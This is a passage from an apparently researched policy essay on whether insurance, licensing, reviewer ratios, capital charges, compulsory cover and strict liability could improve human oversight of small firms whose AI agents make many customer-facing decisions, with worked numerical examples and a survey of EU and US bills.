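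CSIS also quotes the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect such concerns to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims and expect a specialist market to develop, as it did for cyber insurance. Cowbell's new policy supports their forecast, but the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS report and developed the idea behind one of its main recommendations, licensed private bodies that verify AI systems. This is a reason to read the report's forecast with some care, though CSIS discloses the funding and answers its critics at length.

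The claim that uninsurable means prohibited holds for suppliers to banks or hospitals, but not for the firms that have grown fastest, such as Polsia and Medvi, whose customers don't ask for proof of insurance. If insurers excluded AI from every policy, both companies could keep selling, but the people they harmed would have less chance of being compensated.

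## Do insurers make firms improve their oversight?

Cowbell plans to look at how a small firm monitors its AI agents and what the agents are allowed to do before it insures them. If insurers charge careful firms less and turn careless ones away, an owner who wants cover has a reason to narrow the oversight gap. Scholars disagree about how often insurance works this way.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue think insurers often do. *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a Cato Institute piece shortened from their 2012 article, argues that insurers know more about accidents than courts or government agencies do, and lose money if they misjudge a risk. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, lower its prices and win customers from competitors. It can also turn a vague legal duty to take reasonable care into specific instructions, which could help a sole owner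 who doesn't know how many refunds to check.

Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, call this the "regulation thesis" and consider it far too optimistic. They argue that insurance makes people less careful, so much of what insurers do to prevent losses only offsets the carelessness that insurance causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also reports their point that an insurer has little reason to pay for making a customer safer if a competitor can then win the customer with a lower price. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, draw a similar warning from cyber insurance and doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that leads firms to reduce the risks.

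### When does insurance reduce harm?

Trout's model starts from the care a firm would take if it had to pay for all the harm it caused. Even before it buys insurance, a firm may take less care than this, for example because it has too few assets to pay. Insurance then reduces its care further through moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss, while the insurer's efforts to prevent claims increase it. Insurance reduces harm overall only if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, which can happen only if the firm was taking too little care before it was insured.

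The firm with 50,000 decisions a day shows why. Its eight reviewers cost $2,500 a day and catch 80 of its agents' 100 daily mistakes. At $100 a mistake, they save the firm $8,000 a day, so it employs them even without insurance. Suppose the firm buys a policy that pays for every mistake, at a price that stays the same whatever the firm does. The reviewers then save the firm nothing, and it lets them go. An insurer that can verify the reviewers' work could instead charge $2,000 a day with them and $10,000 without them, leaving aside its own costs. The firm would then keep the reviewers, but its customers would be no safer than they were before it bought the policy.

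Insurance can do more to improve oversight at a judgment-proof firm. The firm described earlier had $5 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million in harm, which better oversight could cut to 0.2% for $300,000 a year. If the firm insured the full $100 million with an insurer that could see the oversight, its premium would fall by about $800,000 a year, more than the oversight costs. With only $10 million of cover, its premium would fall by $80,000 and its own expected loss by $40,000, a total saving of $120,000 that would not cover the cost. The oversight saves the firm money only if its cover and assets together exceed $37.5 million, the same threshold that applies to assets alone when a firm is uninsured.

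Liability insurance does not help improve oversight if a firm's customers never notice the harm, because the insurer pays only what the firm owes. If the firm that makes 50,000 decisions a day owes only $20 per mistake on average, no insurer would offer it a discount large enough to pay for its reviewers.

Trout's case study is the few companies that develop the most capable AI models. He finds that they compete to release products first, that their safety research also benefits rivals who did not pay for it, and that they may underestimate rare disasters. He thinks a specialised insurer could correct much of this if it had to cover very large losses. Trout works for AIUC, the startup that sells AI insurance, though he did the research before he joined and AIUC did not fund it. With two of AIUC's co-founders, he also wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which compares AI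 insurance with the fire insurance that rewarded safer building in early Philadelphia.

### Does the model fit a small firm?

Trout finds little sign that the big developers are judgment-proof, but a small, highly automated firm that uses AI without developing it, and rents its computing, may well be. This gives insurance more to correct. Overconfidence may add to the problem, since Trout cites research that startup founders are unusually optimistic and willing to take risks. But overconfident people also buy less insurance than they should, so the owners who most need an insurer's advice are less likely to get it.

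Insurers are also unlikely to put much effort into such a firm. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million, and the highest limits advertised for AI are half that. He estimates that cover for technology companies' professional mistakes usually costs 0.3% to 3% of the policy limit. The $2 million policy that a bank might demand from the disputes firm would therefore cost $6,000 to $60,000 a year. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims, so a $20,000 premium would leave about $10,000 for commissions, staff and profit. That would not pay for even a brief expert review of the firm's agents.

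Whether insurance reduces harm also depends on the kind of harm. Trout summarises studies of pollution insurance, which seems to have reduced rare disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. It had a weak effect at best on small, frequent pollution, and sometimes made it worse. Wrong refunds are small and frequent, and many will be below the amount at which a policy starts to pay. A faulty update that affects every customer at once is more like an oil spill, so an insurer has more reason to prevent it.

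Even the sceptics accept that insurers who specialise in one industry can be good at preventing losses, and several AI insurers do specialise. Many small firms also use the same few models, so a specialist can spread the cost of testing one across many policies. If it spent $100,000 testing how a popular model handles refunds, and 1,000 of its customers used the model for that, the test would cost $100 per policy. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that a live AI system is much cheaper to stress-test than a nuclear plant. Such a test can find weaknesses in the model, but it can't show whether a particular owner still reads the alerts.

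The model gives little reason to expect insurers to change small firms much. Trout predicts that requiring many users of AI to insure against everyday harms would reduce harm only a little. This prediction deserves extra weight because AIUC would presumably gain from such a requirement. But the model predicts only the direction of the effects, and some of his evidence on how hard insurers work comes from private conversations.

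### Which tools change what?

Economists distinguish how much a firm does from how carefully it does it. The price of insurance can easily affect how much a firm does. A premium set as a percentage of sales rises as the firm grows, even if the insurer knows nothing about the firm's oversight. Trout argues that such crude prices can still restrain AI companies because they make growth more expensive. At the rates above, however, the restraint is slight. If the disputes firm pays 1% of its sales for insurance, a new $100,000 contract adds only $1,000 to its premium, so the owner will still sign it.

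Insurers can also reward care with lower premiums, but a small firm usually saves too little to pay for staff. Halving a $20,000 premium saves the owner $10,000 a year, a fraction of one salary. That might persuade the owner to set a spending limit for the agents, which costs almost nothing. The Cato Institute article gives a similar example from car insurance, where drivers often get 20% off for installing a device that helps recover a stolen car.

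Insurers often adjust a customer's price based on its past claims, and there is some evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially in larger firms. A small firm's record contains much less information about how careful it is. If a careful firm has a 0.5% chance of a claim each year and a careless one has a 2% chance, the careful firm has about a 95% chance of going ten years without a claim, and the careless firm has about an 82% chance.

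A deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays first, can encourage oversight even if the insurer can't observe it, but only if better oversight reduces what the firm pays. Suppose the firm with 50,000 decisions pays the first $100,000 of its losses each year. Its losses would reach that amount in ten days without reviewers and in 50 days with them, so it pays $100,000 either way and the reviewers save it nothing. If it instead pays half of every loss, the reviewers save it $4,000 a day, which is more than they cost, so it keeps them. The firm's share has to be at least 31% for the reviewers to be worth their cost. Paying a share of every loss also makes each additional decision a little more expensive, which slightly discourages growth.

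Insurers can require specific precautions as a condition of cover. An insurer might insist that no agent can pay out more than $500 without approval, or that the owner can stop all agents within five minutes. Most such conditions don't limit the firm's growth. But if the insurer required a person to read every flagged case, and allowed each reviewer to read no more than 60 cases a day, the firm could grow only by hiring more reviewers or by improving its screen so that it flags a smaller share of cases.

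A condition works only if the firm complies, and checking every firm in advance is expensive. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe a cheaper method, in which the insurer believes what applicants write and investigates only those who later make a claim. If an answer is false, the insurer can cancel the policy. This should encourage honest answers, but when a firm still gives a false one, the people it harmed may go unpaid.

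Continuous monitoring by insurers could influence both how careful a firm is and how much work it takes on. If a firm tripled its customers without adding reviewers, an insurer that sees its daily transactions would know within weeks and could raise the premium or call the owner. If the insurer asked only once a year, it might not find out for eleven months.

An insurer's refusal to cover a firm mainly affects how much business the firm can do, and only where a customer or regulator demands insurance. It also makes the firm more careful if the insurer explains what the firm would have to change to get cover. A blanket AI exclusion gives the owner no reason to improve oversight, because doing so doesn't restore the cover. CSIS calls this regulating "by withdrawal". Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry’s AI Blind Spot*, warns that a broad exclusion could even let an insurer reject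 a claim when human error was the main cause and an AI tool only played a part. Under such a policy, the owner wouldn't gain cover by putting a person in charge of the tool.

Insurance can also help a firm grow. The disputes firm needs a certificate of insurance to win the bank's contract, and AI insurers present helping firms win contracts as a benefit of their product. If the insurer requires very little in return, the firm takes on more business with the same two people.

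### What did cyber insurers achieve?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, because it also covers firms of all sizes against losses from fast-changing software. Cyber insurers long relied on lengthy yearly questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. They now also scan customers' systems for weaknesses throughout the year, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the data. Insurers have also agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

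This is probably the insurers' clearest success, but it's much easier to show that they spread the practice than that they reduced losses. No study seems to have measured how many attacks their requirements prevented. The usual evidence is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. In 2017, WannaCry caused about $60 million in insured losses and NotPetya about $3 billion. Trout reports that the industry's loss ratio that year was still only 32.4%, so insurers had evidently charged enough to cover their claims. But NotPetya cost the world roughly $10 billion, and the loss ratio leaves out most of that damage because it wasn't insured.

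An insurer's loss ratio can fall without its customers becoming safer. If an insurer pays $70 million in claims on $100 million of premiums, its ratio is 70%. If it doubles its prices and nothing else changes, the ratio drops to 35%. Cyber loss ratios jumped in 2020 and 2021, and insurers quickly raised their prices. Trout reports that both ratios and premiums have since returned to roughly their pre-pandemic levels, which suggests that claims fell too. He attributes the surge to the pandemic. If he is right, the end of the pandemic could explain the fall just as well as the insurers' new requirements could.

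A firm can also fail to meet a requirement that its insurer believes it has met. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers found that this protected only the firewall and not the server that the attackers had entered. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, so Travelers avoided the claim, but its requirement had not prevented the attack.

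Insurers have sometimes made it harder for firms to learn from an attack. Schwarcz and Wolff found, and Trout accepts, that after a breach insurers may send in lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer. A written report could become evidence of negligence in court, so the lawyers reduce what the insurer has to pay, but the customer may never find out what to repair. Trout says that laws requiring companies to disclose breaches have reduced the problem because there is less left to hide. Withholding the findings would badly hurt a sole owner whose agents had deleted a client's records, since nobody else in the firm could work out what had happened.

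Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, suggest that insurers may have a reason to preserve the risk of kidnapping. Kidnappers profit from ransom insurance, and insurers profit from the fear of kidnapping. They say ransomware insurance could work similarly. Other scholars dispute this. The argument also applies less to ordinary mistakes by agents, because no criminal chooses a victim according to its insurance, though an insurer would still have no policies to sell if it eliminated a risk entirely.

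Multi-factor authentication is easier for insurers to check than oversight of agents, because it is the same in every firm and they can often test for it automatically. Spending limits and logs that the agents cannot edit are almost as uniform and easy to test. But an insurer cannot use a yes-or-no question to establish whether two people are enough to oversee a firm's agents, because that depends on the trade, the error rate and the quality of the screen.

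### Could an insurer read the agents' logs?

Agents leave much more evidence of how they work than most employees do. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an insurer could use activity logs to price each task an agent does. The method sorts every logged action into a type, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting. It then scores each action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that changes nothing, such as reading a file, counts as adding no risk.

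The scores for a task, together with what is known about the customer, give the expected claim:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim, v is how clearly the loss can be traced to the agent, ρ is the share of each loss that the customer keeps, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the policy limit. E is the average over possible losses. Suppose an agent is about to delete a client's old files, which has a 1% chance of causing a $40,000 loss. If v is 0.8, ρ is zero, the deductible is $10,000 and the limit is $1 million, the expected claim is 0.01 × 0.8 × $30,000 = $240.

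The insurer should have someone review an action beforehand if the review would reduce the expected claim by more than it costs. A $5 review that prevents most of a $240 claim is clearly worth it. But a mistaken $200 refund is below the deductible, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it and gains nothing from a review. Logs can help an insurer decide which actions to review, but they don't give it a reason to prevent losses that fall on someone else.

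Xu and colleagues tried the method on 25,000 simulated tasks for four kinds of customer, and on 1,000 real logs from coding agents. In the simulation, an insurer that charged every user of a product the same price was wrong by an average of $17,700 per task. With the logs and customer data, the average error fell to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would therefore leave, and the price would rise for those who stayed.

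More accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only moves a loss from the firm to the insurer. The worst losses fell when the method also held back risky actions before the agent could carry them out. On the real logs, this reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. It required reviewing 18.8% of the tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers needed to review 51.3% for the same protection. At Polsia, 18.8% of 10,000 tasks a night would still be 1,880 reviews. If an insurer required them, Broca would in effect have to hire staff or do fewer tasks.

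These results depend heavily on assumptions. No insurer has yet published a large set of claims against AI agents, so Xu and colleagues calculated the losses with their own rules and took the dollar amounts from public incidents. An expert audit of 300 of the resulting labels accepted 295, which supports the rules but not the dollar amounts. The pricing test is also partly circular, because the rules calculate the "true" loss from the same features of the log that the price uses. The 72% depends on an assumption about how much of a loss a review prevents, and overloaded reviewers may prevent much less.

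The method performed modestly in the part that used real outcomes. Given one coding task that failed and one that succeeded, the risk score rated the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and about 68% for a neural network trained on the same logs. Xu and colleagues prefer their simpler score because customers and claims staff can check how it works.

The method also needs agents with fixed roles and permissions. The insurer learns from comparable past tasks, and it needs more of them when it has more features to consider. An agent that only handles card disputes could build a useful history within weeks. Xu and colleagues exclude agents that set new goals for themselves, which probably rules out Polsia's agents, since the company's system chooses each customer's nightly task. An owner who wanted this insurance would have to narrow what the agents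 may do, which would itself make them easier to oversee.

### Does certification lead to fewer claims?

AIUC relies on certification instead. It insures agents that meet its own standard, AIUC-1, which covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. At least every three months, outside testers must try to make the agent misbehave. Certification provides more information about an agent's decisions than a SOC 2 report does, but it still mainly tests the agent rather than its owner's oversight. A month after certification, the agent could be serving ten times as many customers while its owner has the same two hours a day to check its work.

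No published claims data seem to link AIUC-1 to fewer losses. Simply comparing certified and uncertified firms would not show whether certification reduces losses, because careful firms are more likely to apply. A study of US car insurance that Trout cites separated this selection effect from the effect of monitoring. Drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were safer to begin with, and they became another 30% safer once monitoring began.

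Such a study of AI firms would take years if it counted only claims. Suppose certification halves a firm's yearly chance of a claim from 0.5% to 0.25%. An insurer would then expect 2.5 claims a year from 1,000 certified firms and five from 1,000 uncertified ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would need at least five years of data to be reasonably sure, and by then most of the firms would have replaced their AI models several times. Mistakes are far more common than claims, so an insurer could get an answer much sooner by sending the same test cases to both groups and counting the wrong decisions that nobody caught.

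## Which policy instruments could set a limit on purpose?

None of the rules, contracts and insurance policies described so far is meant to limit the size of highly automated firms. A legislature that wanted to do that would need an instrument designed for it, and six are worth comparing.

Suppose a firm has two employees, $400 million in yearly income and agents that make 50,000 decisions a day, or about $22 of income per decision. As in the earlier example, the agents get 100 decisions a day wrong, each mistake costs the customer $200, and a screen can flag 500 cases that contain 80 of the mistakes. All the decisions are consequential, meaning they affect somebody's money, health, job or legal rights. The thresholds in the table are invented because no government has set any yet.

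| Instrument | Trigger | Quantity measured | Enforcer | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | More than 10,000 decisions a day | Decisions a day | Licensing agency | Needs approval or must shrink by four-fifths |
| Reviewer ratio | More than 6,000 decisions a day | Decisions per reviewer | Industry regulator | Needs nine reviewers |
| Growth condition | Each doubling of volume | Errors caught, time needed to stop the agents | Regulator, through outside auditors | Stays at 50,000 decisions until it passes |
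| Capital charge | Income above $10 million a year | Yearly income | Financial supervisor | Must keep $48 million in the firm |
| Compulsory insurance | More than 10,000 decisions a day | Cover per daily decision | Licensing agency and insurers | Needs $50 million of cover |
| Strict liability with incident reporting | Harm to a customer | Cost of the harm | Courts and a regulator | Pays up to $7.3 million a year |

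The licence and the growth condition could stop this firm outright, and compulsory insurance could stop it once insurers refused to sell it more cover. The other three instruments would mostly cost it money.

### A licence above an activity threshold

Polsia and Medvi need no licence of their own, but a law could require one from any firm whose agents make more than 10,000 consequential decisions a day. The licensing agency could put the example firm through a simulated emergency before approving it. If the firm failed the test, it would have to cut back to 10,000 decisions a day, which would bring in about $80 million in income at the same prices.

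The agency would also need a way to stop firms that never apply. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a public register of AI agents that could do this. It would link each agent to somebody who can be sued, much as a corporation must register an address for legal papers. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check that its registration was valid, just as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. If the government revoked the registration, others would have to stop dealing with the agent.

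Hadfield wants the register mainly so that courts can find out who is responsible for an agent, and does not propose limiting the size of firms. But the register could also record how many decisions a firm's agents are allowed to make in a day. Patients who order tablets online are unlikely to check the register, so that duty would have to fall on payment processors and advertising platforms.

Licensing can hold back a careful firm if the agency is slow. If a review takes a year, a firm that has just reached the threshold loses a year of growth to competitors that already have their licences. The law could reduce this problem by letting the firm grow provisionally if the agency has not decided within 90 days. A high threshold would also help, because fewer firms would have to apply.

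### A ratio of reviewers to decisions

With the screen, two reviewers can keep up with 12,000 decisions a day, so a law might require one full-time reviewer for every 6,000 daily decisions. The example firm would need nine. At $300 a day each, they would cost about $1 million a year, or 0.25% of its income, so the firm would almost certainly hire them and keep growing. If it refused, its two employees could review enough decisions to support about $96 million in income, provided they did nothing else.

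A stricter ratio could have a much larger effect. If the law required a person to read every decision, the firm would need 833 reviewers, at a cost of $91 million a year, or 23% of its income. Nobody has the data to determine which ratio is right for each trade.

A fixed ratio also prevents a firm from reducing its reviewers when its tools improve. If the firm improved its screen so that it flagged half as many cases without missing more errors, it would need half as many reviewers, but the law would still require nine. The regulator could let the firm apply for a looser ratio after a test, as NuScale did for its control room. The regulator should not set the ratio per flagged case instead, because the firm could then save money by flagging fewer cases.

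### A growth condition that an audit can lift

Under a growth condition, the firm could keep making 50,000 decisions a day but would have to pass an audit before exceeding that volume, and again each time its volume doubled. If the auditor planted 500 known errors and the firm caught 80% of them, that estimate of its catch rate would be accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points. Checking a random sample of real decisions would reveal much less, because if the firm already catches 80 of its 100 daily errors, a sample of 10,000 decisions would contain only about four uncaught errors.

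The regulator would have to decide whether the pass mark should get stricter as the firm grows. If the law allowed 20 uncaught errors a day regardless of the firm's size, the firm would have to catch 80% of its errors at 50,000 decisions a day, 90% at 100,000 and 95% at 200,000. A stricter pass mark for larger firms is hard to justify for ordinary mistakes, because each customer runs the same risk at a firm twice as large, and many of the additional customers would otherwise have gone to another firm that also makes mistakes.

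The case for stricter rules is stronger for sudden failures, because a larger firm harms more people before anyone can react. Suppose a faulty update makes a fifth of all decisions wrong. The firm would then make about 420 wrong decisions an hour, or about 830 at twice its size. To keep the total below 1,000, it would have to stop the agents within 2.4 hours at its present size and within 1.2 hours after doubling. The audit could therefore halve the time allowed for stopping the agents when the firm doubles in size, without changing the required catch rate.

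The law could set the pass marks in advance and give the auditor a deadline, so that the condition doesn't drag on for years as Wells Fargo's cap did. Finding auditors who are both expert and independent is harder. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set a required result, such as a maximum rate of wrong decisions, and license competing private regulators to achieve it. Each firm would have to choose one of these regulators and follow its technical requirements. The closest existing model is FINRA, a private body that regulates US securities brokers under the supervision of a government agency, though it has no competitors.

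Firms would be tempted to choose the most lenient private regulator. Hadfield answers that a regulator that failed to deliver the required results would lose its licence and all its customers, so industry would probably find it no easier to capture than a public agency. This is convincing only if the government can tell when a private regulator is too lenient. Customers often don't notice wrong refunds, so the government would have to plant its own errors at some of the firms. It would also need enough competing regulators to be able to close one. Clark has an interest in how such a system works, because it would regulate Anthropic.

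### A capital charge that rises with volume

Banks must finance part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The international Basel rules require some of this capital for operational risk, which includes mistakes, fraud and failed systems. For smaller banks, the requirement is 12% of a measure of yearly income. At that rate, the example firm would need $48 million in capital.

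If investors want a 10% return on that capital, it costs the firm $4.8 million a year, or 1.2% of its income. That cost would hardly stop a profitable firm from growing, but the requirement could delay a firm that had to save up the capital first. Each additional $100 million in income would require another $12 million in capital.

The charge would probably do more to make the owner careful. In the earlier example of a judgment-proof firm, better oversight paid for itself only if the firm had more than $37.5 million to lose. A firm with $48 million in capital would meet that condition, as long as the owner couldn't withdraw the money and the firm's victims could claim it.

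The comparison with banks is loose, mainly because the Basel measure subtracts the interest a bank pays from the interest it earns, whereas an online seller's $400 million includes what it pays its suppliers. If suppliers received three-quarters of the $400 million and the charge applied to the rest, the firm would need only $12 million. The Basel rates also reflect data on banks' past losses, and nobody has comparable data for AI agents.

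The EU's capital rules for payment companies may be a better model, since one method bases required capital on how much money a company moves. A company that moved €400 million a year would need about €560,000. If it kept 1% of each payment, its income would be €4 million, and the 12% Basel rate would require €480,000. The two methods give similar results for a payment company, but 12% of total sales would be a much heavier burden on a company that sells goods.

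The charge could also lag behind a fast-growing firm. Basel averages income over three years, so a firm whose income grew from $100 million to $200 million to $400 million would average $233 million and need only $28 million in capital.

A careful firm would pay the same charge as a careless one with equal sales. The Basel rules partly address this for larger banks by letting regulators consider a bank's own past losses. A two-person firm's record is too short for that, but a regulator could give it a discount for catching more errors in an audit.

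### Compulsory insurance

An insurance requirement meant to limit size would have to rise with volume, unlike the fixed minimum per claim that applies to Garfield. The EU already ties required cover to volume for companies that start payments from their customers' bank accounts. If the requirement were $1,000 of cover for each daily decision, the example firm would need $50 million, the highest limit any single AI insurer offers. At a premium of 2% of the limit, the policy would cost $1 million a year, which the firm could easily afford.

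The firm could run out of insurance to buy long before the price became a problem. Munich Re, AIUC and Armilla advertise limits totalling $125 million, so even if all three insured it, the firm could not make more than 125,000 decisions a day. Insurers might raise that ceiling as they gained experience, or lower it after a bad year, for reasons unrelated to how well the firm oversaw its agents.

This would give insurers a lot of power over who may trade. To reduce that power, the law could accept a locked reserve of the firm's own money instead of an insurance policy. A government would also have to keep the requirement even when cover became scarce. Trout's model predicts that compulsory insurance against everyday harms would make users of AI only slightly safer, so the best reason to require it is that victims would be paid.

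### Strict liability with incident reporting

Shavell pointed out in 1980 that strict liability can limit how much a firm does as well as make it more careful. Under a negligence rule, a firm with adequate reviewers can double its volume without paying for the additional mistakes they miss, whereas strict liability would make it pay for them.

Strict liability would cost the example firm little. All 100 daily errors would cost it $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year. If it hired enough reviewers to catch 80 of them, the other 20 would cost about $1.5 million a year, or eight cents per decision, compared with $22 of income. The firm would hire the reviewers and keep growing. If a mistake cost $20,000 instead of $200, as a wrong dose of a drug might, the 20 uncaught errors would cost $146 million a year, more than a third of the firm's income. Strict liability would then put strong pressure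 on the firm to stop growing until it caught more errors. It puts the most pressure on the most dangerous businesses, but only if they have enough money to pay.

Incident reporting would help victims find out they have a claim. For example, a firm might have to tell a regulator within three days if one cause had harmed more than 100 people. But an owner who has to report and pay for every known mistake has a reason not to look for mistakes. The regulator would therefore need to look for them itself, using its own test cases and customer complaints, and to punish concealment more severely than the original error.

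People also disagree about who should be liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argues in the findings of a model product liability bill that developers of the most capable models are best placed to prevent harm, because only they control the design and training data. It adds that developers use contracts to shift liability to the companies that build on their models. This is a good argument for making developers pay when the model itself is defective, but a developer can't decide how many refunds an owner checks. The law could let victims claim from the firm they dealt with, and let that firm recover the money from the developer if a flaw in the model caused the loss.

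In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) say it is an open question whether companies that use agents should be strictly liable. They warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents if they can't manage or insure the risk. Legislators could respond by introducing it in stages, starting with large firms and severe harms, and extending it as more insurance becomes available.

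### How could a firm escape?

The owner could divide the firm into five companies that each make 10,000 decisions a day, so that none of them needs a licence. The usual remedy is to count companies under common control as one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on advanced AI models, does this by adding a developer's revenue and spending to those of its affiliates.

Common control is harder to prove when nobody knows who owns a company. In March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring domestic companies to report their real owners to it. If a company's listed owners are false, a regulator could establish who controls it by asking who can change the agents' instructions and whose bank account receives the profits. Under that test, the tasks Polsia does for its 10,000 customers' businesses would count as Polsia's own.

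Splitting a firm into five companies would not reduce a capital charge with no minimum threshold, because five companies that each pay 12% pay as much in total as one. But the victims of each company could claim only its $9.6 million, so the law would have to make the whole group liable for any member's mistakes.

The firm could meet a reviewer ratio by hiring nine people who approve everything they see. Testing reviewers with planted errors would expose this. The test should also include correct cases that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The regulator could also limit how many cases one person may review in a day and require that reviewers be able to stop the agents.

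The firm could also pay another company to run the agents and claim that it makes no decisions itself. Medvi already leaves prescriptions and shipping to suppliers. The law could count each decision against both the supplier that made it and the firm in whose name it was made. A supplier's reviewers should count only for the hours they spend on that firm's cases. Otherwise, the same nine people could satisfy the rule for fifty firms.

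Finally, the owner could move the company abroad. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, quoted in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026), argues that companies can change jurisdiction so easily that no government can effectively regulate whether software controls them. This argument is much stronger against rules about who may own or control a company than against rules about selling to a country's residents. A government can apply a licence or a ratio to every firm that serves its residents, wherever the firm is based, and order local banks and payment processors to refuse those that don't comply. Hadfield's register would similarly rely on buyers. A firm that took only cryptocurrency from consumers could still avoid these controls, but it would probably struggle to reach $400 million in sales.

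### What would a limit cost customers?

A limit that turned customers away could do them more harm than the firm's mistakes. The firm's agents get one decision in 500 wrong at a cost of $200, so the average harm is 40 cents per decision. A customer sent to a competitor that never makes mistakes but charges $1 more would be 60 cents worse off on average. If a mistake costs $20,000, the average harm is $40 per decision, and the customer is better off with the competitor unless it charges over $40 more. A limit on size is therefore easier to defend for prescriptions, where mistakes cost more, than for refunds.

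Limits can also protect established companies. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Hadfield's history of registration includes medieval guilds, whose members had exclusive rights to a trade and shared the resulting profits. A large telehealth company like Hims & Hers could immediately move nine employees into reviewing, while a new firm would have to find and train nine reviewers. The fixed cost of an audit is also hardest on the smallest firms.

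To avoid favouring large companies, a legislature could base every threshold on activity rather than headcount. A bank with 50,000 employees whose agents made 50,000 decisions a day would then need as many reviewers, and the same audit, as a two-person firm whose agents made as many. A high threshold would exempt firms with $1 million in sales. Large companies would still afford compliance more easily, but they couldn't avoid the rules by citing the size of their staff.

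Some critics of highly automated firms have concerns that none of the six instruments would address. Davis, a professor of business and sociology at the University of Michigan, expects AI-run companies to use personal data to pay each worker as little as possible and charge each customer as much as possible. Davis cites an app on which US nurses compete for hospital shifts by offering to work for less. In another example, 40 volunteers ordered the same items from the same stores at the same time through the delivery service Instacart and were shown different prices. An agent that sets pay or prices this way is working as intended, so a reviewer would find no error to correct.

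Davis wants governments to use labour, antitrust and consumer protection law against such practices, and to require companies to disclose their owners and directors so that software cannot own a business. These proposals don't cap the size of firms, but stricter labour law could affect it. DoorDash, a US delivery company, has about 340 drivers for each employee. If the law treated such workers as employees, some firms that look tiny would lose their exemptions as small employers.

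### Do current laws and bills cover firms that only use AI?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A company that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. The developer must design the system so that those people can understand its limits, override its decisions and stop it. After a postponement, these duties apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

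The Act will cover the example firm if it decides who gets a loan. This applies even if the firm is based outside the EU, as long as its decisions are for use there. If the firm only decides refunds, the high-risk duties generally won't apply. The Act requires oversight to match the risk and the system's autonomy, so a regulator could object to two people overseeing 50,000 loan decisions a day. But the Act doesn't set a ratio of people to decisions, so the firm could argue that its screen and spending limits were enough.

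The main US proposals target the companies that develop the most capable models. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Additional duties begin for developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The example firm's revenue is well above that threshold, but the bill would not apply to it because it rents its models and has trained none.

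Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that companies that only use other firms' AI would have the "lightest requirements" under the bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists no requirements for such companies, and it is probably the better guide because it goes through the bill section by section.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised version of the FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, which would license models rather than the firms that use them.

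The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to a growth condition. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could help a customer harmed by the example firm's agents. But the limits would apply to the development of AI models, not to how many customers a two-person firm could serve with them. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

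The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order the shutdown of powerful AI systems, also would not cover the example firm. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

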